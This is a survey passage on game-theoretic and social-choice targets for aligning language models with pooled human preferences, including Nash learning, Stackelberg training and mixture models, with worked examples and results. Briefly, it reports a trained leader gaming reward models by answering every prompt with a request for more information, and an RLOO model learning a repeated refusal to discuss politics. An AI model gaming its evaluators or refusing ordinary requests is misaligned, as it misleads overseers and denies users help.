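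average utility of the alternative ≤ [k/(4c)] × average utility of the von Neumann winner

The ratio is at most 1.31 for k = 2 and about 5 for k = 10, and this bound approaches k/2 as k grows. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a substantially better ratio when k is large. For standard RLHF, the worst-case ratio for large k is at least about k, which is twice the bound above, and it can be far worse with a KL constraint and some ways of sampling pairs.

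The bound gets worse as people become more consistent because noise in their choices shows how strongly they prefer one response to another. Someone who picks a response 55% of the time probably cares less than someone who picks it 95% of the time. If everyone always picks what they prefer, this information disappears. In the Pell Grant example, the von Neumann winner would omit information that 20% of users value highly. The guarantee also concerns the average person, so a policy can meet it and still serve a small group very badly.

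### Random and cautious answers

One objection is that a policy shouldn't give different answers to the same question at random. For many questions, one answer wins every majority vote, and the policy always gives that answer. It randomizes only when there is a tie or no Condorcet winner. In those cases the guarantee applies only before the random choice, so if the policy answers A, 60% of annotators would still have preferred C.

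Munos and colleagues see the randomness as an advantage because it reflects the diversity of people's preferences. In their example with three equally common types of people, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time and changes smoothly as the groups' sizes change, while RLHF jumps from one response to another. But a response's share doesn't generally match the size of the group that likes it best. In the three-group example, B is the favourite of 35% of people and gets 20% of the answers, while C is the favourite of 25% and gets 30%. With two responses and a 51% majority, the equilibrium never chooses the minority's favourite, and a swing of two points reverses the answer. Developers who want to represent minorities therefore need a different target.

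The von Neumann winner also maximizes the win rate against the worst-case opponent, even if no competitor would ever play that way. Against an opponent that picks A, B and C equally often, always answering B wins 53% of the time, but the von Neumann winner wins only 50%. Guarding against the worst case is more useful when the opponent is unknown or can adapt.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) argues that Nash learning is not cautious enough because it still averages over the opponent's responses. Two policies can have the same average win rate even if one does very badly against some of those responses. The paper replaces the average with a risk measure, such as the mean of the worst third of outcomes. Against a uniform opponent in the three-group example, this measure gives A a score of 0.40, B 0.35 and C 0.25, so the first update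 favours A instead of B.

Their main theoretical result is that a single policy playing against itself is enough to find the equilibrium even with a risk measure, so developers don't have to train two models. The proof relies on translation invariance, meaning that adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the measure. Their printed definition also requires the measure to fall when outcomes improve, and no measure can satisfy both requirements. The self-play argument works if the measure rises when outcomes improve, as the mean of the worst third of outcomes does.

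The paper is motivated by harm to unusual users, but its main analysis averages over annotators before applying the risk measure to the opponent's responses, so it can't detect a response that divides annotators. A more general version applies a second risk measure to groups of annotators or types of harm, which fits the motivation better. Horwitz and colleagues report better safety results and no statistically significant drop in overall win rate.

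### What other payoffs can achieve

Nash learning uses the preference probability as the payoff. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask which other payoffs would have the same advantages. They replace each probability t with Ψ(t), where Ψ can be any function, and assume that no two responses tie.

The game always selects a Condorcet winner, when there is one, if and only if Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(½) for every majority and below Ψ(½) for every minority. A preference model can therefore misestimate the size of every majority without changing the result, as long as it gets each majority's direction right.

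When there is no Condorcet winner, Shi and colleagues require the policy to stay within the Smith set, also called the top cycle. If Ψ has no jump at one half, this adds exactly one condition, which the ordinary payoff meets: Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½), so that one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a policy stays inside the set because an opponent could otherwise copy it but leave out the responses from outside the set. The opponent would then break even against the inside responses and beat the outside ones, so the original policy would lose overall.

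A pairwise classifier can violate this condition unless developers average over both orders of the responses. The KL penalty causes a separate problem because it makes the policy keep some probability on everything the reference model might produce. With two responses, a 60% majority, a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the regularised policy gives the majority's choice only 73% of the time. With τ = 0.01, it gives that choice more than 99.99% of the time.

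Other rules besides the von Neumann winner are Smith-consistent. Using log-odds as the payoff in the three-group example changes the mix only slightly, to 0.52, 0.19 and 0.29. Counting every majority as one win gives each response a probability of one third. Both mixes contain only responses from the Smith set, so choosing between them depends on how much the size of a majority should count.

If preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model, a developer might want a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so that a response with 49% support against its only rival appears 49% of the time. Shi and colleagues call this preference matching. They also prove that in these games, no smooth payoff function that depends only on the preference between the two responses can make this policy the unique equilibrium for every set of scores. A payoff that also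 depends on the total number of responses can do it, but for a language model that number is huge and unknown.

The theorem covers games without a KL penalty. With one, exact matching is possible in the special case where the payoff is the log-odds, the reference model is uniform and τ = 1. The equilibrium then gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Real reference models are far from uniform, so a developer would also have to correct for the reference model's probabilities. Matching is not always desirable, because it would make a model regularly give answers that most people consider worse.

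## Targets based on successive improvement

In the game behind Nash learning, each player chooses a response without seeing the other's, but chatbot users can read an answer and ask for a better one. Two recent proposals base their targets on this step from one response to the next.

### A leader and a follower

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, let the two players move in turn. One policy, the leader, gives a response. A second, the follower, sees it and tries to give one that annotators prefer. The leader therefore does best by giving the response that is hardest to beat. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first.

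In the three-group example, the options are:

| Leader's response | Follower's best reply | Leader's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.40 |
| B | A | 0.35 |
| C | B | 0.25 |

The leader always plays A, the response with the highest worst-case win rate. Randomising would not help, because the follower sees the leader's response before replying. The von Neumann winner wins half its comparisons against an opponent that can't see its answers, but against this follower it would win only 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 34.5%.

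If there is a Condorcet winner, the leader plays it, because the follower can then do no better than repeat it. With the five voters, both players answer blue.

Voting theorists call the leader's rule minimax, or the Simpson–Kramer rule. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect it, because a response ties with its own copy, but adding slightly different variants can. Suppose we replace A with three versions of it that each lose to one of the others two-thirds of the time. Each version then has a worst-case win rate of 0.33, so the leader switches to B, whose worst-case win rate is 0.35.

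The leader can also choose a response that loses to every other response. Suppose 45% of annotators rank W above X, Y and Z, the other 55% rank it below them, and preferences among X, Y and Z form a balanced cycle. X, Y and Z each have a worst-case win rate of 0.33, while W's is 0.45, so the leader plays W even though a majority ranks it last, whereas the von Neumann winner assigns W zero probability.

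A developer must also decide whose answer to show. In the three-group example, the follower's answer is C, which has the lowest Borda average and loses to B 75% of the time. When preferences are cyclic, a response can beat the previous answer and still be a poor final answer.

### Training the two policies

Both players pay a KL penalty for drifting from a reference policy. With a penalty weight of τ, the follower's best policy is

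follower(y' given y) ∝ reference(y' given y) × exp(p(y'≻y)/τ)

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, give the matching formula for the leader, which favours responses that the follower does badly against. The version in the proof by Pásztor and colleagues leaves out the follower's penalty. With uniform references and τ = 0.1 for both players, the leader in the three-group example plays A 50% of the time, B 35% and C 15%. With τ = 0.01, it plays A more than 99% of the time.

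To save memory, Pásztor and colleagues train one language model to play both roles. Each update has four steps:

1. The model answers a prompt as the leader.
2. It receives the prompt, its own answer and the instruction "Improve the previous answer!", and answers again as the follower.
3. A preference model estimates the probability that annotators prefer the first answer to the second.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that the leader raises this probability and the follower lowers it. The follower's part of the update gets a larger weight.

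The larger weight makes this a two-timescale method, in which the follower learns faster than the leader. The leader's results are only informative if the follower already replies well. But too large a weight is harmful. In tests on the smallest model, raising it from 5 to 10 made both players worse.

This game avoids the circling that occurs in self-play, because the follower's task never changes. The best reply to A is C, however often the leader plays A. Once the follower has learned its replies, the leader chooses among options with fixed win rates.

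Pásztor and colleagues could guarantee only that the average of the policies converges. Formenti and colleagues prove that the final policies converge too if each player uses a mirror-descent update like the one in Nash-MD. The bound on the leader's error is multiplied by 1 − ητ at each update, where η is the leader's step size. For ητ = 0.05, about 90 updates reduce the bound a hundredfold. The proof assumes a finite list of responses with known win rates, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

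"Stackelberg" also describes several other training methods, with different players. In STA-RLHF, the language model is the leader and the reward model is the follower, according to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026).

### Results with trained models

Pásztor and colleagues ran their main experiment on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings of responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a reward model for each attribute and treated the five models as five annotators, two of whom always preferred simpler or shorter answers. For 57% of prompts, the resulting preference function had at least one cycle among 20 sampled responses.

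The experiments started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each row won against each column. RLOO is a standard RLHF algorithm.

| | Base model | RLOO | Nash-MD | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 59.3 | – | 39.3 | 38.7 |
| Nash-MD | 72.1 | 60.7 | – | 49.7 |
| Leader | 73.4 | 61.3 | 50.3 | – |
| Follower | 80.0 | 65.6 | 59.4 | 60.5 |

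The leader tied with Nash-MD, and the follower beat every other model, including its own leader. The follower gets a second attempt, but a second attempt alone helped little. When models tried to improve their own answers, the new version won 54.9% of the time for the base model, 49.3% for Nash-MD and 40.3% for RLOO. The Stackelberg follower improved those same answers 60.0% of the time, although it had never trained on them.

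The advantage shrank with larger models. At 1.5 billion parameters, the leader won 38% of its comparisons with Nash-MD and the follower won 51%. At 3 billion, they won 36% and 49%. Two attempts at these sizes were about as good as a single answer from Nash-MD. Pásztor and colleagues think longer training or a different weight on the follower might close the leader's gap.

The five reward models that guided the training also judged this experiment, and they agreed with the human ratings on only 59% to 78% of held-out pairs. In one misleading result, from a run with equal weights on the two players, the 1.5-billion-parameter leader won 85% of comparisons with the base model by answering every prompt with a short request for more information. Such answers score well on two of the five attributes regardless of the question.

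A larger experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. A 70-billion-parameter model judged the pairs of answers during training. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares answers, and IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check. The last row shows a model that other developers trained from the same starting point with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

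| Model | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval, unadjusted | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8 | 14.3 | 67.5 |
| Leader | 35.0 | 25.6 | 71.7 |
| Follower | 44.6 | 34.5 | 61.9 |
| DPO | 33.4 | 40.2 | 75.2 |

Both players improved greatly on AlpacaEval, where they did better than the DPO model with the adjustment for length but worse without it. The follower scored almost ten points lower than the leader on instruction following. The starting model scored only 59.9 when it had to improve an earlier answer, perhaps because the prompt was longer, so training didn't cause this gap. A developer who shows users the second answer would still have to fix the problem.

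No people judged the trained models in either experiment. Formenti and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about small comparisons like these. They trained a leader only to avoid responses on which an adversary could make five preference models disagree. This leader had a different goal from the Stackelberg leader but did about as well, with a language-model judge preferring its answers 50.7% of the time.

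### Trying again for a single user

Preference models usually represent a population, but an individual user may want something the majority doesn't. Pásztor and colleagues propose using the follower for inference-time refinement, which improves answers by generating more of them after training. If the user rejects the leader's answer, the follower generates another in response to it. If the user rejects that too, the follower responds to its own answer.

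Suppose the three groups are equally large and the user's favourite is A. The Nash policy picks each response a third of the time, so it produces A within two draws with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 56%, and within three draws with probability 70%. In the Stackelberg game the leader is indifferent between the responses, so suppose it also picks one at random. The follower then replaces A with C, C with B, and B with A. The user sees A within two draws if the first response is A or B, which has probability 67%, and sees every response within three draws.

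The comparison favors the follower because the Nash policy sometimes repeats answers that the user has already rejected. A policy that picked answers at random without repeating any would also reach A within two draws 67% of the time.

When groups are unequal, drawing answers without repeats can satisfy more people than using a leader and a follower. In the original three-group example, the leader shows A and the follower shows C, so the two answers include the favourite of 40% + 25% = 65% of people. Two independent draws from the Nash policy include the favourite of 55% of people on average, and two draws without repeats raise this to 67%. Showing A and then B raises it to 75%.

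The follower chooses C because everyone whose favourite is not A prefers C to A, whereas only some of them prefer B to A. C is therefore the safer improvement, but B is the favourite of more of these people. The right second answer depends on whether the user wants any improvement on A or their favourite answer.

Pásztor and colleagues tested repeated sampling with the smallest model. For each attribute, they compared the best of several answers from the trained model with the best of the same number from the base model.

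| Answers drawn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 59% | 46% | 40% | 34% |
| Nash-MD | 73% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Leader, then follower | 74% | 77% | 77% | 77% |

The gain came entirely from the second answer. Further answers kept improving correctness but did worse on simplicity and brevity. RLOO fell behind because it had learned to repeat the same refusal to discuss politics, so drawing more answers did not help. The "users" were again the reward models, and the follower received no information about why a user had rejected an answer.

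### A random walk over responses

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, take repeated improvement as the definition of the target. Their method, Markov Chain from Human Feedback, moves at random from one response to another and favours moves that annotators would approve of. The probability of moving from x to y is

P(x→y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(U(x,y))

where π₀ is the reference policy and the utility U(x,y) is higher the more annotators prefer y to x. The target policy gives each response as often as the walk visits it in the long run. If U is the win rate of y over x divided by τ, the formula is the same as the follower's, with a reference that ignores the earlier answer. The target is then what we would get by letting the follower improve its own answers forever.

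If U is the log-odds, exp(U) is simply the odds that an annotator prefers y to x. From A, the odds are 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 for B and 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 for C, and staying at A counts as 1. With a uniform reference, we divide by the total of 3.04 to get the first row:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

In the long run, the walk spends about 37% of its time at A, 35% at B and 28% at C. If it starts from a random response, B is the most likely response after one step, at 38%, because the first step mostly reflects how each response does against a random opponent, which is what the Borda rule measures. After two steps, A is the most likely, at 37%.

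The idea comes from random-walk ranking, of which PageRank is the best-known example. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) proposed the walk that Makur and Singh later used to test the Bradley–Terry model. The walk moves to a random opponent if that opponent wins. In simulations that followed the Bradley–Terry model, with 400 items and only some pairs compared, the ranking error kept falling as the number of labels per pair grew. Four similar walks with other rules for moving retained some error however many labels they had.

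Without the Bradley–Terry model, the random-walk winner depends on the rule for moving between responses. For the three groups, Rank Centrality puts B just ahead of A, 0.366 to 0.364. A walk that always moves, choosing between the two opponents in proportion to their win rates, puts A first with 0.35. A walk that moves only to majority winners visits all three responses equally often. A developer who wants the response that a random walk visits most therefore has to justify the rule for moving.

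*Voting with the Graph* (2025) tried Rank Centrality as a baseline for combining preferences in training on AI feedback, but used it to rank responses rather than as a policy for generating them.

### How the random walk compares with Nash learning

The speed of the walk depends on the cyclic part of the utility, which here means the largest error that remains when we approximate U(x,y) as closely as possible by a number for x plus a number for y. If this error is δ, Koriyama and Liang prove that each step multiplies the distance from the long-run distribution by at most

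min(1 − exp(−2δ), δ)

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the three-group example with log-odds, δ is 0.71, the same as the cyclic part in the Hodge decomposition. Each step therefore removes at least 29% of the distance. Starting from equal probabilities, the distance falls faster than this minimum rate, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.3 after one step and 0.7 after two. If preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, δ is zero and the walk reaches its target in one step. That target is the policy that standard RLHF would find with the same scores and reference.

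Koriyama and Liang also compare the target with the KL-regularised Nash policy for the same utility. As δ approaches zero, the distance between the two policies shrinks faster than δ. Both methods start from the RLHF policy and make the same first-order correction for cycles, which two steps of either method are enough to capture. In a simulation with 20 responses and mildly cyclic preferences, the two policies were nearly identical.

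The result doesn't say much about weak penalties. Dividing win rates by a smaller τ makes every utility larger, including its cyclic part:

| Utility | δ | Nash policy (A, B, C) | Random walk (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.71 | 0.38, 0.36, 0.27 | 0.37, 0.35, 0.28 |
| Win rate, τ = 0.1 | 1.67 | 0.44, 0.32, 0.24 | 0.38, 0.34, 0.29 |
| Win rate, τ = 0.01 | 16.7 | 0.51, 0.21, 0.28 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

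As the penalty weakens, the Nash policy approaches the von Neumann winner. The walk almost always cycles from A to C to B and back to A, spending a third of its time on each, so the sizes of the majorities no longer affect these shares.

A weak penalty can make the walk miss a Condorcet winner. Suppose 55% of annotators rank V above X, Y and Z, and the other 45% rank it below all three. Suppose also that X, Y and Z form a balanced cycle, in which each loses to one of the others 67% of the time. V beats each of them, but only 55% of the time. With τ = 0.01, the walk therefore almost always moves from each of the three to the next one in the cycle, and it spends less than 0.1% of its time at V. V is both the Stackelberg leader and the von Neumann winner.

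When the cyclic part is small, the choice between the walk and Nash learning can depend on how hard each is to implement. The guarantees for Nash learning usually require sampling from a mixture of the current and reference policies, which is difficult for language models. The walk needs a model that can produce a suitable next response from any response, but developers would have to build it only once and could also use it to refine answers for individual users. However, when the cyclic part is small, both methods are close to RLHF with a well-fitted reward model, so neither can improve on it much. When the cyclic part is large and the penalty is weak, the case for Nash learning is stronger because it keeps its worst-case guarantee.

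Refinement by random walk doesn't help with every response either. In a balanced cycle of three, always moving to the best reply reduces the average number of draws needed to reach a user's favourite from three to two. But Koriyama and Liang show that favouring preferred moves can make some responses harder to reach. If one response ties with all the others and the others form a cycle, the walk tends to keep circling among them, which is bad for a user who wants the tied response.

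Koriyama and Liang have not tried their method on a language model and leave a practical implementation to future work. The closest existing test applied the Stackelberg follower repeatedly, and the benefit stopped after the second answer.

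## Differing annotators and several criteria

The targets in the last three sections depend only on the preference function, which pools everyone's labels. Once labels are pooled, a developer can't see which preferences belong to the same person, and so can't always tell how many people share a given set of preferences. Other choice models and targets distinguish between groups of annotators, or between the criteria by which people judge a response.

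### Random utility and mixtures

A random utility model assumes that each choice starts with a random draw of utilities, one for every response, and that the person picks the response with the higher utility. Only the order of the utilities matters, so, ties aside, the model amounts to a probability distribution over rankings. The three-group example is a random utility model with three possible rankings. Bradley–Terry is also a random utility model, in which each utility is a fixed score plus an independent Gumbel error.

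Every draw is a consistent ranking, but the pooled preferences can still be cyclic, as with the three groups. Random utility models in general therefore need not satisfy even weak stochastic transitivity. Some researchers describe them all as strongly transitive. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) does so, but it defines random utility models narrowly, as those with one fixed score per option plus independent errors from a single distribution, and the claim is true of that class.

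People who share an outlook still disagree on some comparisons, so the practical version is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Each group k has a share w_k of the population and its own scores r_k:

p(y≻y') = Σ w_k × logistic(r_k(y) − r_k(y'))

Suppose each of the three groups gives its favourite a score of 4, its second choice 2 and its last choice 0. Each group's preferences then satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but pooling them produces a cycle in which 58% of choices favour A over B, 67% favour B over C and 54% favour C over A.

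### Fitting a mixture

If developers knew each annotator's group, they could fit one Bradley–Terry model per group. Expectation–maximisation (EM) is a standard method for the case where they don't. It starts from a rough guess at the shares and scores, then repeats two steps:

1. For each annotator, calculate the probability of belonging to each group, given the annotator's labels and the current scores.
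2. Refit each group's scores, weighting every annotator's labels by these probabilities, and set each group's share to its average probability.

Suppose there are two equally large groups of annotators. The first picks the shorter response 80% of the time and the second picks it 20% of the time. If an annotator picked the shorter response in three of four comparisons, those labels are (0.8³ × 0.2)/(0.2³ × 0.8) = 16 times as likely to come from a member of the first group as from a member of the second. The annotator therefore has a 16/17, or about 94%, probability of belonging to the first group, and their labels count mostly towards that group's scores.

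Each round either raises the probability of the recorded labels under the model or leaves it unchanged, but the method can still settle on a poor solution, so researchers usually run it from several starting points. Adding a group never worsens the best possible fit to the training labels, so researchers have to choose the number of groups using held-out labels or a penalty on complexity.

The same idea works without reward models. Using DPO instead of refitting in the second step gives one policy per group. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits this approach to *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026).

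### Several orderings in one language model

Chawla and colleagues used a mixture to explain cycles in language models' own choices. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks asked factual questions about which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The other two asked which joke is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit, using dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment. Each pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings.

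They first tested whether one score per item plus independent noise could explain the answers. For triples of items ordered by Borda score, they measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, and compared the average shortfall with that in simulated data from single-score models. The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all cases. It remained significant when they looked at one wording and one order at a time, so changes in the prompt can't fully explain it.

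The test rules out one kind of model without showing that a mixture is the right replacement. Chawla and colleagues mention that correlated errors or comparisons that weigh several qualities could also be the cause. They then fit a mixture of up to five orderings, each with some chance of a random answer, using Bayesian sampling instead of EM.

To test prediction, they hid all answers on a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and repeated this for each fifth. In most cases the mixture predicted the hidden choice rates at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with or without random answers. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

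The number of orderings is harder to interpret. Chawla and colleagues say the gains on jokes and cities are small because the fitted mixtures have almost a single ordering, but their results show clearly more than one for five of the seven models on jokes and four of the seven on cities. The extra orderings can also reflect factual confusion. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. A mixture that predicts well is therefore not evidence that a model holds several sets of values.

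The study is even less informative about people. Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human Moral Machine answers and found three orderings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The first tends to protect children and pregnant women, and the second tends to protect doctors and executives. But the answers were pooled across the crowd, so the same weights could arise if 26% of people always favoured high status or if everyone did so in 26% of their choices.

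### What pairwise labels cannot identify

Even with unlimited labels on every pair, the preference function may not determine the groups. These two populations have the same preference matrix:

| | Half A≻B≻C, half C≻B≻A | Half B≻A≻C, half C≻A≻B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate in every pair | 50% | 50% |
| First choices | A 50%, C 50% | B 50%, C 50% |
| People who prefer A to B and B to C | 50% | 0% |

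Nobody in the first population likes B best, but half of the second does. No method that uses only pooled comparisons can distinguish the two populations. Three responses have six possible rankings, so describing a population takes five independent shares, but the preference matrix contains only three independent numbers. With four responses, describing a population takes 23 shares, and the matrix contains six independent numbers.

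Assuming that each group follows a Bradley–Terry model reduces the number of unknowns. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that pairwise probabilities alone generically identify a mixture of two such groups if there are at least five items. Four items are too few because there are more unknowns than equations. Two groups have 2(n − 1) free scores and one free share, while n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each of which gives one equation. Four items therefore give seven unknowns and six equations, while five give nine unknowns and ten equations.

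"Generically" means with exceptions so rare that drawing scores and shares from a smooth distribution would almost never produce one. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) contrasts this with strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions. The exceptions matter here because they include a polarised population. If two equally large groups have exactly opposite scores, each option in every pair is preferred 50% of the time, whatever the scores are.

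Populations close to an exception can be identified in principle, but doing so takes far more data. If two groups of annotators have opposite scores and make up 52% and 48% of the population, every win rate lies between 48% and 52%. Detecting a 52% majority on a single pair takes about 3,900 labels by the formula used earlier, and recovering the scores requires measuring differences within that range.

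### What rankings and identities add

Asking people to rank three responses solves the problem in the table, because the rankings directly show how common each order is. Asking only for the favourite of the three would also distinguish the two populations. For this reason, Chidambaram and colleagues argue for feedback on three responses.

Rankings can also identify more groups. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) cites a theorem that, under the Luce model of rankings, full rankings of m items generically identify up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! groups. Rankings of eight responses are therefore enough for six groups. InstructGPT's labelers ranked up to nine responses, but the theorem assumes that the share of people giving each ranking is known exactly, which would take many people ranking the same responses.

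Recording which annotator made each comparison can replace collecting full rankings. If everyone has a consistent ranking, a person who prefers A to B and B to C must rank them A≻B≻C. Two comparisons per person, collected for each possible chain, are therefore enough to find how common each ranking of three responses is. Annotators' mistakes complicate this, as they did in the experiments on individual cycles.

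Asking annotators the same question twice also shows whether an even split comes from two opposed groups or from indifference. Members of opposed groups repeat their answers, while indifferent people do so only half the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies how forced choices hide ties and make them hard to distinguish from lasting differences. A "no preference" option would record some of these ties.

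A second label from the same person can also help a developer who wants to maximise average utility. In the Pell Grant example, if each group follows a Bradley–Terry model, 41.5% of labels favour the information. If everyone were alike, the average gain of 1.2 units would correspond to 77%. The percentages differ because the logistic curve flattens out, so the low-income students' gain of ten units adds little more to the vote than a gain of three would. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that pairing each label with another from the same annotator is enough for an approximate correction to DPO.

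Given labels from every group on every pair, the paper derives an exact correction, a training loss that leads to the policy with the highest average utility. This loss uses only the comparisons on which all groups agree, and the paper proves that no direct loss of this kind can use the others. Fitting a separate reward model for each group makes use of those comparisons too, but requires more training and storage.

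### Learning a distribution of scores

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, doesn't try to recover the groups. It replaces each response's single score with a distribution that represents how its value varies with the hidden context. One version gives each response a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

p(a≻b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

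Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version is categorical and assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. Both train on ordinary comparisons by maximizing the probability of the recorded choices. A response that often but not always beats poor responses, and sometimes beats excellent ones, gets a wide distribution.

A developer can then choose responses cautiously. Suppose response a's score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and b's has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The model predicts that a wins 60% of the time. At the first percentile, though, a scores −3.7 and b scores −0.7, so a risk-averse policy chooses b.

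Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on the mixed dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The jailbreak rate is again how often a model scores the harmful answer higher.

| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, by first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
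| Categorical, by first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from the caution, since both versions did worse than the standard model when ranking by the mean. Both also help to detect hidden context through r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. In the normal version, Siththaranjan and colleagues found an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so the values are only comparable within one version.

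The model assumes that the scores of a and b are independent. The labels don't contain this information, and in reality both scores come from the same person. The normal version also can't represent a majority cycle, since the response with the higher mean always wins the majority. The categorical version can represent some cycles, like the one among Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries X, Y and Z.

The cautious choice also depends on a baseline that comparisons can't determine. In the Pell Grant example, we could set the value of leaving the information out to 0 for everyone. Including it is then worth −1 to most users and 10 to low-income students, so the worst case favours leaving it out. Or we could say that, for low-income students, leaving it out is worth −10 and including it is worth 0. If the other users' values stay the same, the worst case now favours including it, although nobody's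 choices have changed. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' utilities avoids this dependence.

### Giving each group its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a target for developers who want a policy to reflect the population. Ideally, the policy would give each response as often as people rank it first. This rule is called random dictatorship because it is equivalent to picking a person at random and giving that person's favourite response. In the three-group example, the policy would give A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%.

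The two populations with 50% on every pair have different first choices, so no algorithm can always find this policy from pairwise data. But the data do limit how large each group can be. Everyone who ranks A first prefers A to each alternative, so their share can't exceed A's lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues calculate this limit u for every response and set

π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(y')

For the three groups, the limits are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. They sum to one, so they must equal the true shares, and the policy is exactly proportional. For the five voters, the limits are 0.4 for red, 0 for green and 0.6 for blue, which also match the first choices.

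When the population splits evenly on every pair of the three responses, each limit is 0.5 and the policy gives each response with probability one third. Each group gets at least two-thirds of its share. No algorithm can guarantee more, because any two of the responses could each be the favourite of half the population, and some response must have a probability of at most one third.

The method satisfies four axioms:

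- **Monotonicity:** moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one response to another, the policy favours it too.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** each response's probability is at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. The fraction may depend on the population, and here it is at least 1/Σu.
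- **Population-bounded manipulability:** a group with share w can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences.

The last limit is loose, since it would let a group of 20% reach 60%. The tighter limit u/(u + 1 − w) shows that none of the three groups in the example could gain by misreporting. Standard RLHF and Nash learning both violate the last two axioms.

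Proportional alignment is incompatible with always choosing the Condorcet winner. With the five voters, a Condorcet rule must always answer blue, but proportionality requires some probability for red. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting β that shifts the policy towards responses with high limits:

π(y) ∝ u(y) × exp(β × u(y))

With β = 10, the three-group policy becomes 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08. As β grows, the policy approaches the Stackelberg leader's choice, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

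An experiment tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, using 100,000 sampled comparisons. Films chosen by standard RLHF and Nash learning beat a randomly chosen film about 78% and 77% of the time, but both methods gave no probability to some people's favourite films. With β = 0, the new method's choices won only 60% of the time, but every film got at least 49% of its proportional share. The limits on the films' shares were not very tight, averaging 0.19, while the true shares of 20 films must average 0.05.

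The experiments with a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, used simulated preferences. For questions about favourite colours, β = 0 won 62% of the time against the original model and gave every colour at least 9% of its proportional share. DPO won 86% of the time but gave at least one colour almost none of its share. The differences were smaller on two tests with more realistic prompts, where GPT-4.1 made the comparisons. In a test of writing style, for example, the lowest fraction of a proportional share was 50% with β = 0 and 38% with DPO, and the win rates were 84% and 85% respectively.

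These experiments don't address the problem of near-copies. If we add an exact copy of A to the three-group example, both copies have a limit of 0.40, and together they get 57% of the probability instead of 40%. A developer would therefore have to group similar responses first.

### When favourites are unpopular

Giving each group its favourite can mean giving most people an answer they dislike. Suppose three equally large groups have A, B and C as their favourites, and everyone's second choice is D. The exact proportional policy never gives D, because nobody ranks it first, even though two-thirds of people prefer D to whichever response the policy gives.

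Kim and colleagues' method avoids the worst of this only because it can't identify the groups exactly. D's lowest win rate is 0.67 and each of the others' is 0.33, so the policy gives D 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. A developer who had annotator identities could follow the population more closely, but doing so would serve most people worse.

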